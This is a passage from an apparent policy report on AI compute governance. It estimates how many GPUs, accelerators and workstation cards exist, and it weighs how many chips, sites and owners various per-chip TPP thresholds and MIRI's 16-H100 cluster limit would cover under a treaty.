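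The count excludes laptops because their makers solder the graphics chip to the main circuit board instead of buying a card. JPR includes laptop chips only in a wider series on all PC graphics processors, and its public summaries don't give the number that are discrete. TechSpot (2026) used JPR's market shares and other ratios to estimate that the industry shipped about 20 million discrete processors in the second quarter, including both cards and laptop chips. Subtracting the 12.5 million cards leaves about 7.5 million laptop chips. A treaty covering "every discrete graphics card" would need to specify whether it included laptop chips, since they would add about 60% to the number of new devices.

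Shipment figures also include chips that no user has bought yet, because chips go first to companies such as Asus, which build the cards and pass them on to shops and PC makers. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) cites a warning from the website 3D Center that the strong first quarter may partly reflect card makers stockpiling chips before memory prices rose. Over several years the difference mostly disappears, because the stockpiled chips eventually reach buyers. But on the day a treaty took effect, a few million chips could still have no final owner to declare them.

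JPR also revises its numbers after publication. PC Gamer reports that the firm added 400,000 AMD cards to its count for the last quarter of 2025, which raised AMD's share from 5% to 8%, and that it once counted Intel data-center chips as gaming hardware by mistake. The total for 2025 is now 44.8 million. Some of JPR's figures are also inconsistent. It reported a 10% rise for the second quarter of 2026, but a rise from 11.8 million to 12.5 million is only 6%. In November 2026, two releases a week apart gave the third-quarter fall in desktop cards as 4% and 9.9%. An error margin of 5% either way seems reasonable for a single quarter.

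### From shipments to cards in use

JPR also publishes the number of cards in use, called the installed base, but the figures in its free summaries are forecasts. The edition for the first quarter of 2026 forecast 183 million cards in 2029, and the next edition forecast 193 million in 2030. A year earlier, *PC AIB shipments follow seasonality, show nominal increase for Q4’24* (Peddie, 2025) had forecast only 119 million for 2028. These forecasts can't replace a present count, and they change too much between editions to be a good check on one.

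The alternative is to add up past shipments and assume how long a card lasts. JPR's figures for recent years are nearly complete, but the older ones have gaps:

- For 2023, AleksandarK (2023), in *JPR*, reprints a count of 6.3 million for the first quarter. Tom's Hardware's *More than 251 million GPUs shipped in 2024, according to new research* (2025) gives 8.9 million for the third, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs GPU market share from Nvidia as GPU shipments rise slightly* gives 9.5 million for the fourth. The sum below assumes that the second quarter matched the first.
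- For 2022, the sources conflict. Lilly (2026), in *Desktop GPU Shipments Surge To 4-Year High*, puts the first quarter at 13.4 million, but the growth rates in the release that AleksandarK reprinted imply 10.2 million for that quarter and 7.2 million for the last one. A straight line between the first and last quarters gives 41 million cards for the year from the higher starting point and 35 million from the lower. The sum uses 38 million.
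- For 2021, TechPowerUp (2021) has 11.47 million for the second quarter and 12.7 million for the third. The first and fourth quarters are averages of their neighbors.
- For 2020, Dow reports 11.0 million in the last quarter. His forecast of 0.3% annual growth to 43 million cards in 2025 implies about 42.4 million for the whole of 2020.

Each year in the table runs from October to September, so the last column shows how many cards would have been in use at the end of September 2026 if every card lasted exactly that many years.

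| Shipped in the year to September | Cards (millions) | Assumed life (years) | Cards in use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 47.4 | 1 | 47 |
| 2025 | 41.3 | 2 | 89 |
| 2024 | 35.8 | 3 | 125 |
| 2023 | 28.7 | 4 | 153 |
| 2022 | 43.9 | 5 | 197 |
| 2021 | 46.4 | 6 | 244 |
| 2020 | 43.2 | 7 | 287 |

Service life affects the total far more than the gaps in the data do. Each year of life beyond the fourth adds more than 40 million cards, while the conflicting data for 2022 change the total by about 3 million either way. JPR's forecasts imply a fairly short life. If shipments fell by 2.5% a year from 2025, as the firm predicted in September 2026, 193 million cards in 2030 would equal a little over four and a half years of shipments.

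Gamers seem to keep their cards longer than that. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 begins 2026 as one of the most popular* (2026) lists the 30 most common graphics processors among users of Steam, an online store for PC games, in December 2025. About a quarter of the desktop cards on the list, weighted by use, were models that Nvidia launched in 2019 or earlier, and two of those date from 2016. The evidence is limited because shops sold some of the old models for years after launch, and the older entries may include laptop versions. Still, it fits a six-year life better than a life of four or five years. Six years gives about 240 million cards, with a plausible range of 200 million to 290 million.

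As with accelerators, treaty drafters would also have to consider unused cards. Dow puts total shipments from 1981 to the end of 2020 at 2.083 billion cards, and shipments since then bring the total to about 2.3 billion. Most of those cards are obsolete or already scrapped, and no drafter would want them on a register. But a working card from 2020 sitting in a drawer raises the same problem as a retired A100.

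Future shipments are uncertain. Tom's Hardware quotes Peddie as expecting the market to shrink by almost 10% in 2026, but shipments in the first nine months were about 8% higher than a year before. JPR now expects annual shipments to fall from 44.8 million cards in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. If that happens, a rule covering every card would require fewer new registrations each year, while the number of accelerators kept rising.

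### What the Steam survey can show

Shipment totals don't show how many of the cards are powerful. JPR sells a breakdown into five market segments, but that wouldn't separate an RTX 5090 from the next model down. The best free evidence on individual models is the Steam Hardware Survey. Each month Valve, which runs Steam, asks a sample of users for permission to record their computers' components, then publishes each model's share. Valve says it selects users at random and keeps the survey anonymous.

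Steam's hardware survey covers only people who play games through Steam and agree to take part. It is unlikely to include office workstations or racks of gaming cards that companies have bought for AI work. This bias is a problem for a treaty because inspectors would most want to find cards gathered to train models. The survey is better suited to estimating how many powerful cards are in homes.

The sample also changes from month to month. In February 2026, the share of surveyed systems with an RTX 5070, an upper-midrange card, jumped from 2.87% to 9.42%. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is the world's most popular gaming GPU* (2026) suggests that the Chinese New Year holidays may have brought in more users from China, many of them in internet cafés. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that the card's share was back to 3.68% by November. Similarly, in February 2025 the share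 of systems set to Simplified Chinese rose by 21 percentage points to just over half. Internet cafés buy midrange cards in bulk, so months with more café users make expensive cards look rarer than they are.

One month's share is therefore weak evidence, but the ratio between two similar cards' shares is steadier. In November 2025, the RTX 5080 was 48% as common as the RTX 5070, based on the shares in Lilly (2025), *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey*. A year later it was 47% as common, based on figures in the-geek.ru's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam*, even though both cards had become much more common.

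### Estimating RTX 4090s and 5090s

Because these ratios are steady, we can estimate how many cards of a given model shipped. We start with all the desktop cards that shipped while the model was on sale, estimate how many belonged to its generation, and multiply that number by the model's share of that generation on Steam.

The Steam survey gives a fairly direct measure of the RTX 5090's share. In November 2025, the card was in 0.36% of surveyed systems, and the six desktop cards of its generation that Lilly lists were in 7.61%. The 5090 therefore made up 4.7% of the group. Its share may have risen since, because high-end sales spiked in the second quarter of 2026, so the estimate uses a range of 4% to 5.5%.

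The RTX 4090's share of its generation's desktop cards takes more guesswork. HotHardware's *Steam's New Hardware Survey Shows Big Changes* (2025) reports that the card was in 0.72% of systems in February 2025, one of the distorted months. That was at most 3.4% of the desktop cards in its generation. By December it was missing from the 30 most common models, so it was in at most 0.81% of systems. Five other desktop cards of its generation were on that list, with a combined 10.8% of systems. If the three remaining models had about 0.7% each, the 4090 made up at most 6% of its generation. The estimate uses 3% to 6%.

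| Step | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping period counted | October 2022 to December 2024 | January 2025 to September 2026 |
| All desktop cards shipped | 72.9 million | 80.3 million |
| Nvidia's share | 85% (assumed) | 92% (close to JPR's figures) |
| Nvidia cards | 62 million | 74 million |
| Part belonging to the model's generation | 50–80% (assumed) | 50–80% (assumed) |
| Cards of that generation | 31–50 million | 37–59 million |
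| Model's share of its generation | 3–6% | 4–5.5% |
| Units | 0.9–3.0 million | 1.5–3.3 million |

The weakest assumption is that between 50% and 80% of Nvidia's cards belonged to the newest generation. Nvidia keeps selling older and cheaper models for years, and nobody publishes the split. The Steam shares could also be off in either direction. Buyers of basic cards for office PCs rarely use Steam, so the method probably overstates how common expensive cards are among all shipments, but it also misses the 4090s and 5090s that went straight into servers.

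Estimates based on the number of Steam users are lower. A commenter in *Steam Hardware Surveys* (2018), a hardware forum thread, put the number of active users at about 120 million. This is a poor source, and one person may use two computers, but it gives the right order of magnitude. At the RTX 4090's 0.72% share, those users would own about 860,000 of the cards. If the RTX 5090 has kept pace with the 5080, its share in November 2026 was about 0.62%, or 750,000 cards. Both figures are closer to minimums because they leave out everyone who doesn't use Steam.

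Two other figures can rule out very high estimates. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, and IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) reports that only 2.32% of systems had a card with that much memory in November 2026. With 120 million users, that would be 2.8 million cards across all 24-gigabyte models. However, the share had fallen by 3 percentage points in a month, and TechPowerUp suspects a fault in how Steam reads memory.

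The other check compares the estimate with the market's value. I-Connect007 reports JPR's estimate that the desktop card market was worth $8.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $730 for each of the 12 million cards shipped. The method above implies that between 260,000 and 420,000 RTX 5090s shipped that quarter. At the launch price of $2,000, they would account for 6% to 10% of the market's value, which is believable for the most expensive card on sale.

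A reasonable central estimate is about 2 million of each model. The head counts and the upper ends of the table give a range of 1.6 million to 6.3 million for the two together. Even the top of that range is under 3% of the desktop cards in use. A threshold that caught these two models and nothing below them would exempt nearly all gamers but still cover cards in more than a million homes.

### Workstation cards

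There is no public count of workstation cards. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, treats them as a separate class from entry-level, midrange and high-end boards, but gives only the total for all four. JPR also has a report on workstations, which are whole computers rather than cards. Its public summary, on the website GraphicSpeak, gives 8% growth in the last quarter of 2024 but not the number of machines.

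Nvidia makes most of these cards but doesn't publish unit sales for them. It has reported revenue from "professional visualization", the business that includes them, which one could divide by an average price to estimate unit sales, as Epoch AI does for accelerators. The estimate would be much less precise, because professional cards cost from a few hundred dollars to nearly $10,000. A billion dollars of revenue could mean 1 million cards at an average of $1,000 or 200,000 at $5,000, and no public data shows which average is closer.

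The shipment total includes workstation cards, so it sets an upper limit on their number. If one desktop card in 20 were a workstation card, about 12 million would be in use, though that share is only an illustration. Most would be modest models for design software. The few top models matter most to a treaty. One is the RTX PRO 6000, which uses the same chip design as the RTX 5090 and has three times the memory. Companies buy these top cards for AI work, and Nvidia sells a version for servers. A count of them would be more useful to a treaty drafter than a better count of cheap gaming cards, and the simplest way to get one would be to require Nvidia to provide it.

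### All PC graphics processors

The broadest count includes integrated graphics, the small graphics processors that Intel and AMD build into the main processors of ordinary PCs. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y*, counts 75.5 million graphics processors of all kinds shipped in desktops, laptops and workstations in the second quarter of 2026. If TechSpot's estimate of 20 million discrete ones is right, about 55 million were integrated. Another 72.8 million shipped in the third quarter.

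The number of these in use is poorly known. Peddie (2026), in *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, forecasts an installed base of 3 billion in 2029, about ten years of shipments at the 2026 rate. Earlier forecasts were very different. A JPR release for the last quarter of 2020, reprinted by TechPowerUp, forecast 419 million for 2025. One quarter later, the forecast for the same year was 3.333 billion, according to TechPowerUp (2021). The lower number can't have been right, because the industry was then shipping 119 million processors a quarter and would have passed it within a year. In early 2024, TweakTown reported a JPR forecast of almost 5 billion by 2026.

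A better estimate would be of little use to a treaty. JPR counts about 120 graphics processors for every 100 PCs shipped, because many computers have both a discrete and an integrated one. A register of all graphics processors would in effect be a register of the world's PCs, with many PCs listed twice. At the second-quarter shipment rate, it would gain nearly ten entries a second, about three-quarters of them for integrated graphics.

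The obvious choice is therefore to exclude integrated graphics, but only below a set performance limit. Tom's Hardware quotes Peddie as saying that integrated graphics have become powerful enough to take sales from the cheapest cards. If the trend continues, a rule that covered every discrete card and no integrated processor would require owners to register some cards slower than exempt laptops.

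## How many chips each per-chip threshold captures

At the end of September 2026, a threshold of 21,000 TPP would have covered roughly 11 million chips, and a threshold of 4,800 roughly 30 million. The count rises to about 57 million at 2,400, 89 million at 1,600 and 270 million for a rule that covers every discrete graphics card. The computing capacity covered rises much more slowly, from about 27 million H100-equivalents at 21,000 to 41 million at 4,800 and 59 million with every discrete graphics card included. These totals are calculated from each chip's rating and the estimates of accelerators and graphics cards above, and they are rough for thresholds below 4,800.

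### Rating the chips

Most advertised speeds need converting before they give TPP. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, the product page for the company's top gaming card, advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second) and gives no number format beside the figure. The architecture paper that Nvidia published for the same cards shows that this is the sparse 4-bit speed. The dense speed is half as high:

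3,352 ÷ 2 = 1,676

1,676 × 4 bits = 6,704

A customs officer who forgot to halve the figure would get 13,408, which is close to the value for an H100. One who also assumed 8-bit operations would get 26,816, which would put a gaming card above the highest threshold.

The table gives dense ratings for 13 products. H100-equivalents here are TPP divided by 15,824.

| Chip | Class | Dense speed (trillion per second) and format | TPP | H100-equivalents | Highest line that covers it |
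|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, rack-mounted | Data center | 5,000 at 8 bits | 40,000 | 2.5 | 21,000 |
| AMD MI325X | Data center | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,920 | 1.3 | 4,800 |
| H100 SXM and H200 | Data center | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 1.0 | 4,800 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation | 2,015 at 4 bits | 8,061 | 0.51 | 4,800 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 1,676 at 4 bits | 6,704 | 0.42 | 4,800 |
| L40S | Data center | about 730 at 8 bits | about 5,800 | 0.37 | 4,800 |
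| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 661 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 0.33 | 4,800 |
| A100 | Data center | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 0.32 | 4,800 |
| RTX 5090 D | Gaming, for China | about 1,190 at 4 bits | about 4,750 | 0.30 | 2,400 |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 900 at 4 bits | 3,602 | 0.23 | 2,400 |
| H20 | Data center, for China | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 0.15 | 1,600 |
| RTX 5070 | Gaming | 494 at 4 bits | 1,976 | 0.12 | 1,600 |
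| RTX 3070 (2020) | Gaming | 163 at 8 bits | 1,300 | 0.08 | Every card |

The gaming ratings, except the 5090 D's, come from Nvidia's architecture paper, and the workstation rating comes from Nvidia's companion paper for professional cards. The B200 and MI325X figures follow from the multiples of an H100 that Epoch AI assigns them. The figures for the L40S and 5090 D are less certain. The L40S uses the same chip design as an older workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada, which Nvidia rates at 728.5 trillion 8-bit operations, so the two cards should have nearly the same TPP. The 5090 D's figure of 4,750 is converted from the commonly quoted specification of 2,375 AI TOPS.

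Chips sold under the same product name can have different TPPs. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists a version for ordinary expansion slots at 1,513 trillion sparse 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 12,104, about three-quarters of the standard H100's. The RTX PRO 6000 also comes in a 300-watt edition with a TPP of 7,023. These differences don't move any of the chips across a candidate threshold, but a register that recorded only "H100" would overstate the capacity of some entries.

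TPP also overstates how fast gaming cards are at training. When a chip multiplies large tables of numbers, it keeps running totals, and training software usually keeps them at 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Using 32-bit totals cuts the RTX 5090's 16-bit speed from 419 trillion operations per second to 209.5, while the RTX PRO 6000 stays at 503.8. The professional card is therefore 2.4 times as fast with 32-bit totals, although its TPP is only 20% higher. If a treaty rated chips only by their 16-bit speed with 32-bit totals, the 5090 would score about 3,350 and drop below the 4,800 line.

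### Sorting the stock by rating

Epoch AI's counts by model end in late 2025, when 2.7 million accelerators had a TPP of at least 21,000, 11.8 million were between 4,800 and 21,000, 3.4 million were between 2,400 and 4,800, and 1.5 million were between 1,600 and 2,400. The 3.4 million figure includes a midpoint estimate of 600,000 for Amazon's older chips.

The chips delivered since then have to be placed by inference. If the stock grew from 19.3 million to 30 million chips by the end of September 2026, and from 17 million to 40 million H100-equivalents, the new chips averaged about 2.15 H100s each. Accelerators above the 21,000 line average about 2.5, while those still on sale below it, such as Google's TPU v6e and Huawei's Ascend 910C, average about 0.9. If *s* is the share of new chips above the line:

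2.5*s* + 0.9(1 − *s*) = 2.15

This puts 78% of the new chips above the line, or 8.3 million of 10.7 million. Data on Google's purchases support a high share. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments grew by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026 while their total capacity doubled, so the average TPU's capacity rose from about 2.1 H100s to 2.5. The low and high estimates below assume 8 million to 13 million new chips, with 70% to 85% above the line. They count the rest as between the 4,800 and 21,000 thresholds, although some new Cambricon chips probably belong below 4,800.

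Gaming cards are harder to sort because the only separate estimate is for RTX 4090s and 5090s, which together number about 4 million. The calculation extends that estimate to cheaper models using Steam's survey, in which the RTX 5080 was about 2.8 times as common as the 5090 in November 2026, and the RTX 5070 about 5.9 times as common. It assumes that the 5070 Ti, which scores 2,812, sold as well as the 5080, and that the previous generation had the same mix of expensive and cheaper models.

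Those assumptions imply about 22 million cards between 2,400 and 4,800, or 5.6 for every 4090 or 5090. About 24 million more fall between 1,600 and 2,400. That band also includes the RTX 3080 and 3090 from 2020 and some of AMD's faster cards. The table adds 6 million for these as a guess, with a range of 3 million to 12 million.

The table's counts of workstation cards are only rough estimates. They are based on the earlier illustrative figure of 12 million cards in use and the assumption that 5% score at least 4,800, 15% at least 2,400 and 25% at least 1,600. The true numbers could easily be three times higher or lower.

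### Chips and capacity at each line

Each row in this table includes everything in the rows above it. The last row adds all remaining desktop cards to the accelerators, and no row includes laptop chips. Capacity uses Epoch AI's 8-bit definition, which matches TPP for the gaming cards.

| Line | Accelerators (millions) | Workstation cards (millions) | Gaming cards (millions) | All chips (millions) | Capacity (million H100-equivalents) |
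|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 11 (8–14) | 0 | 0 | 11 (8–14) | 27 (20–36) |
| 4,800 | 25 (20–31) | 0.6 | 4 (1.6–6.3) | 30 (22–39) | 41 (30–52) |
| 2,400 | 29 (22–35) | 1.8 | 26 (11–41) | 57 (33–82) | 46 (32–61) |
| 1,600 | 30 (23–37) | 3 | 56 (23–90) | 89 (47–136) | 50 (34–67) |
| Every card | 30 (23–37) | 12 | 228 (190–280) | 270 (220–330) | 59 (38–84) |

The next table shows how much each step adds.

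| Step | Chips added (millions) | Capacity added (million H100-equivalents) | Capacity per added chip | Main source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line, at 21,000 | 11 (8–14) | 27 (20–36) | 2.5 | Number and mix of accelerators sold in 2026 |
| 21,000 to 4,800 | 19 (12–27) | 14 (10–19) | 0.73 | Hopper prices and the mix of TPU versions |
| 4,800 to 2,400 | 27 (12–44) | 5 (2–8) | 0.19 | Number of RTX 4090s and 5090s, which sets the scale for cheaper models |
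| 2,400 to 1,600 | 32 (14–55) | 4 (2–7) | 0.13 | The same, plus the guess for older and AMD cards |
| 1,600 to every card | 181 (140–230) | 9 (4–17) | 0.05 | How long cards last, and their average speed |

The low and high values for the first four steps assume that every input is off in the same direction, so the ranges are wider than 90% intervals would be if the errors were independent. The range for the last step reflects uncertainty only in the total number of cards and their average speed.

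The ranges at the top and bottom depend on completely different inputs. For the upper two lines, a drafter could narrow the range by asking a handful of chip designers for their sales by model. Nvidia could report the number of H100s and H200s in a day. At 2,400 and 1,600, most of the uncertainty comes from gaming cards, so better data on accelerators would hardly help. Nvidia's sales by model would help there too, but not on the last line, where the uncertainty is about how many old cards still work.

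Measuring capacity by TPP would raise the first row's capacity, but not its number of chips, because a rack-mounted B300 would count as 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5. If half of the 11 million chips above 21,000 were rack-mounted B300s, the row's capacity would be about 34 million H100s instead of 27 million.

### The line at 21,000

A threshold of 21,000 excludes every chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H100s, H200s and H800s in Epoch AI's data have a combined capacity of 4.4 million H100-equivalents. The threshold also excludes Google's TPU v6e, Amazon's Trainium2 and AMD's MI300 series. In total, it excludes about 19 million accelerators, with a combined capacity of about 13 million H100-equivalents.

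Every Huawei and Cambricon chip in the database is also below this threshold. The Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 12,800. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, assumes that Huawei's next model, the 910D, will roughly match the H100. China could hardly object that the threshold covers Chinese designs, but the United States might object that it covers only American ones.

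The threshold would also exempt the chips that the United States now lets Nvidia and AMD sell to China case by case. CNAS estimates that buyers worldwide had received about 2 million H200s. Exports to China are capped at half of each chip's American sales, which CNAS estimates would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, including some MI325Xs. If Washington approved every chip that newly qualified, including the H100, the total could reach 2.3 million.

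The share of chips above this threshold has been growing. In late 2025, when Epoch AI's detailed data end, the threshold would have covered 14% of accelerators and 39% of their capacity. Less than a year later, the shares were about 37% and 68%. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, and both shares will keep rising if most new accelerators remain above 21,000. The chips already below the threshold, which total 13 million H100-equivalents, would remain outside it for as long as their owners kept them.

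### The line at 4,800

Lowering the threshold to 4,800 brings in nearly all the missing accelerators, so that it covers about 98% of accelerator capacity on the central estimates. It also adds some 4 million gaming cards. The largest group of accelerators still outside is Google's TPU v5e, a weak chip that exists in large numbers.

Several common products are close to the 4,800 threshold. The A100 exceeds it by 4%, so rounding the threshold up to 5,000 would exempt a million A100s and A800s (about 320,000 H100-equivalents) while still covering the top gaming cards. A drafter who wants a round number should therefore choose one below 4,800.

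China's own chips are harder to place because their published ratings disagree. Epoch AI cites a Bernstein report that gives the Ascend 910B a TPP of 5,120, but the range of speeds quoted for that chip corresponds to scores from 4,480 to 6,400. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has three possible scores:

- 4,096, from a reported 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits;
- 4,493, from Bernstein;
- 5,520, from a reported 345 trillion operations per second at 16 bits.

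The capture table counts the 910B as covered and the Siyuan 590 as exempt. Reversing both choices would remove 600,000 chips from the 4,800 row and add at least 135,000. This would have a small effect on the world total, but it could determine whether an inspector in China counts a whole data center. A treaty with this threshold would need an agreed test for chips with disputed ratings, as well as a list of approved data sheets.

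### The lines at 2,400 and 1,600

The next two steps add mostly gaming hardware. Lowering the threshold from 4,800 to 2,400 adds 22 million gaming cards and only 3.4 million accelerators. The accelerators in this band are old or built to run trained models, so they average about a fifth of an H100's rated speed, nearly the same as the gaming cards. An inspector can therefore infer little about the rated speed of a chip in this band from its class.

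The 2,400 threshold also separates cards that share a chip design. The RTX A6000, a workstation card from 2020, scores 2,478 and is covered, while its gaming counterpart, the RTX 3090, scores 2,278 and is exempt. A company with both cards would have to register only the A6000s.

The H20 falls just below the threshold, which therefore excludes 1.5 million H20s, roughly a million of them delivered in 2024. In a 2025 analysis, the Institute for Progress (IFP) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million more, worth over $16 billion, before the US government told Nvidia that the exports broke US rules on supercomputers. Later figures from Epoch AI suggest that fewer than half of those chips arrived.

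A treaty that misses the H20 loses only 224,000 H100-equivalents of coverage by the usual measure, which understates the chip's usefulness because it ignores memory speed. IFP estimates that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at running finished models, despite having only 15% of the H100's TPP. There is some reason to count this speed even in a treaty aimed mainly at training, because developers use finished models to generate training data and run them repeatedly during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

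A threshold of 2,300 would cover the H20 and few, if any, extra gaming cards, since none of the gaming cards Nvidia rates in its architecture paper falls between 2,300 and 2,400. A threshold of 1,600 would cover the same H20s plus about 30 million gaming cards. The alternative is to add memory bandwidth as a second test, which IFP has proposed for American export controls.

### Every discrete graphics card

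The last step adds about 181 million cards, most of them much slower than an RTX 5070. The RTX 3070, a midrange card when it was new, has a TPP of 1,300, and many cards in use are cheaper or older. The table uses an assumed average TPP of about 800 for these cards, one-twentieth that of an H100, with a range of about 400 to 1,200.

At that rate, 20 cards equal one H100, but there are enough of them to add about 9 million H100-equivalents. All gaming cards, including the fast ones, have a rated capacity of about 18 million H100-equivalents, a little under half that of all accelerators. Their practical capacity for training is lower, partly because of the slower 32-bit running totals and because the cards are spread across many homes.

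The capacity estimate for this line depends heavily on the average rating of the remaining cards, which nobody measures well. If that average were 400 instead of 800, the added capacity would halve to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, but the number of registrations would stay the same.

### Products designed to fall below a line

Every count above assumes that manufacturers don't react to the threshold. Nvidia's response to American export controls suggests that they would, and quickly. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and data-exchange speed. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly than the A100 and H100 but calculated just as fast. A threshold based on TPP alone would cover both new chips. In October 2023 the United States dropped the data-exchange test, which ended their legal sale to China.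 The H20, which passed the new tests, began shipping about four months later.

Nvidia also reduced the performance of its best gaming cards for China to keep them under 4,800. The RTX 4090 D scores about 4,710 and the later RTX 5090 D about 4,750, compared with 5,285 and 6,704 for the standard cards. There are no public sales figures for either. If they made up a fifth of the estimated 4 million top gaming cards, the count in the 4,800 row would fall by 800,000 cards, or roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents. A threshold of 4,700 would cover both models, but Nvidia could then design a card that scored below it.

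How much this weakens a treaty depends on how powerful an exempt chip can be. To match 1,000 H100s, a buyer would need:

- 756 chips like the MI325X, just below 21,000;
- about 3,300 chips like the 5090 D, just below 4,800;
- about 6,700 H20s, just below 2,400;
- about 9,900 chips just below 1,600.

At a threshold of 21,000, a manufacturer can build an exempt chip that is better than an H100, so many buyers would lose little by choosing it. At 4,800, a buyer needs more than three times as many chips, along with more servers, cables and electricity. These extra requirements discourage evasion but don't prevent it. Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers when they couldn't legally buy anything better from Nvidia.

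Existing chips cannot be redesigned, so the central counts hold for the day a treaty takes effect, but they become less reliable each year after that. A threshold that covered nearly all accelerators at the start could cover a falling share of new ones if manufacturers found enough buyers for chips just below it. A treaty could counter this with a clause letting the parties lower the threshold quickly, or with a performance-density test like the one in American law, although neither would help with chips that had already shipped.

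### Exempting consumer cards

A treaty could avoid most of the growth in the lower rows by exempting gaming cards. The table shows the effect of exempting all gaming cards while still covering workstation cards.

| Line | All chips (millions) | Chips left after the exemption (millions) | Share of chips removed | Capacity removed (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 11 | 11 | 0% | 0 |
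| 4,800 | 30 | 26 | 13% | 1.5 |
| 2,400 | 57 | 30 | 46% | 5.8 |
| 1,600 | 89 | 33 | 63% | 9.5 |
| Every card | 270 | 42 | 84% | 18 |

With the exemption in place, the choice among the lower thresholds has much less effect on the number of chips covered. Lowering the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 adds about 7 million chips instead of 59 million. The added chips total 1.2 million H100-equivalents and are mostly the TPU v5e, the H20 and Amazon's older chips. A drafter already willing to exempt gamers could therefore set the threshold at 1,600 and cover the H20 without multiplying the size of the register.

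The American rule for chips below 4,800 exempts slower workstation cards but not the RTX 4090 or 5090. A treaty with the same exemption would cover about 33 million chips at a threshold of 2,400 and 35 million at 1,600 or below, and the 4,800 row would not change.

Both versions require someone to define a consumer card, which is hard to do from the hardware alone. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card, share a design with 192 processing blocks. They differ mainly in memory and in how many blocks Nvidia enables, 170 in the RTX 5090 and 188 in the RTX PRO 6000. Under a complete exemption, the treaty would cover the professional card and exempt the gaming card largely because of how Nvidia labels them. A performance ceiling on the exemption, as in American law, limits how much a manufacturer can gain by relabeling a product. At a ceiling of 4,800, the most powerful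 exempt gaming card would have about three-tenths of an H100's performance.

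## How many sites and owners a cluster threshold captures

A cluster threshold avoids the need to define a consumer card, but it requires counting sites. At the end of September 2026, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would probably have covered between 14,000 and 73,000 sites, with the lower half of that range more likely. The range is wide because nobody lists small clusters. A few hundred sites probably hold about three-quarters or more of the computing capacity, and five companies own most of the chips.

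### MIRI's limit in hardware

Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as any set of chips with a total TPP above 253,184 (16 × 15,824) or accelerator memory above 1,280 gigabytes (16 times the H100's 80). Chips belong to the same set when they are in the same place, when the links between separate servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or when their owners network them to work on one job. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than that, so chips in two homes don't count as one set unless their owners network them for a shared job.

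The draft also gives the limit as 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the combined speed of 16 H100s. The TPP of a single H100 is the same number, so an official who mistook the speed for a TPP would set the limit at one H100.

The table shows how many chips of each kind it takes to pass each test, based on the TPP ratings given earlier and the manufacturers' memory sizes. The rule applies at the smaller number in each row.

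| Chip | Memory (GB) | Chips needed by TPP | Chips needed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, rack-mounted | 288 | 5 | 5 |
| B200, in a standard server | 180 | 8 | 8 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 | 13 | 6 |
| H100 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 141 | 17 | 10 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 | 32 | 14 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 48 | 54 |
| A100, 80 GB version | 80 | 51 | 17 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 | 129 | 107 |
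| H20 | 96 | 107 | 14 |

If a chip has more than 80 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent of rated speed, a cluster of them reaches the memory limit before the speed limit. The H20 is the extreme case. A per-chip threshold of 2,400 TPP misses it, but two ordinary eight-chip H20 servers exceed the memory limit with only 2.4 H100-equivalents of rated speed between them. Scher and colleagues added the memory test to prevent owners from splitting a banned training run across several small clusters. The test also settles most of the argument over how to rate the B300. If the B300 is rated at its 8-bit speed, it takes eight chips instead of five to exceed the speed limit, but five already exceed the memory limit.

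Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so the limit in practice is one or two servers. Two H100 servers hold exactly 16 chips and are exempt because the draft says "greater than", but adding a third in the same building means all three are covered. Two H200 servers are covered under the memory test, and a single B200 server is covered under both tests. The same rule therefore covers more small owners with each new generation of hardware, even if they buy no more servers.

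The rule could also cover places that aren't data centers. A design studio with 14 RTX PRO 6000s in its desktop computers would pass the memory test, and so would an internet café with 107 RTX 5070s. Whether the draft covers them depends on how its unwritten annex defines an AI chip.

"Accelerator memory" needs a definition too. Apple has sold desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory shared by the main and graphics processors, and three of them would exceed 1,280 gigabytes. Researchers use Apple's chips for AI. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of the chips that AI papers mention, projects 998 mentions for Apple this year and 472 for AMD.

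### Why the limit is 16

Scher and colleagues chose a cluster threshold that fits their limits on training. They assume that 16 H100s run 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed. The chips would then take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to perform 10²⁴, where the ban begins. An owner just below the cluster threshold could therefore train past 10²² operations in about a week without being monitored, but would find it impractical to break the ban.

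Cost was another reason. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many.

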